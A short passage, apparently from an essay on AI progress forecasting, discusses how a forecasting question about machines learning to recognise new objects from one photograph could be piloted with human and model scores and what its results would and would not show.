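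The organisers should also run a small pilot with other objects before anyone makes a forecast, and publish the scores of people and current models. Without those scores, forecasters would have to guess how far machines had already got, as ESPAI's respondents did. If current models matched people in the pilot, the organisers could make the photographs harder or drop the question.

The new question is narrower than the original. Success with manufactured objects wouldn't prove that a machine could learn a new species of animal from one picture, since animals change shape as they move and differ from one another. A failure would also be weaker evidence if the leading labs entered only models they already sell, because one of them might have been able to build a better system within the year.
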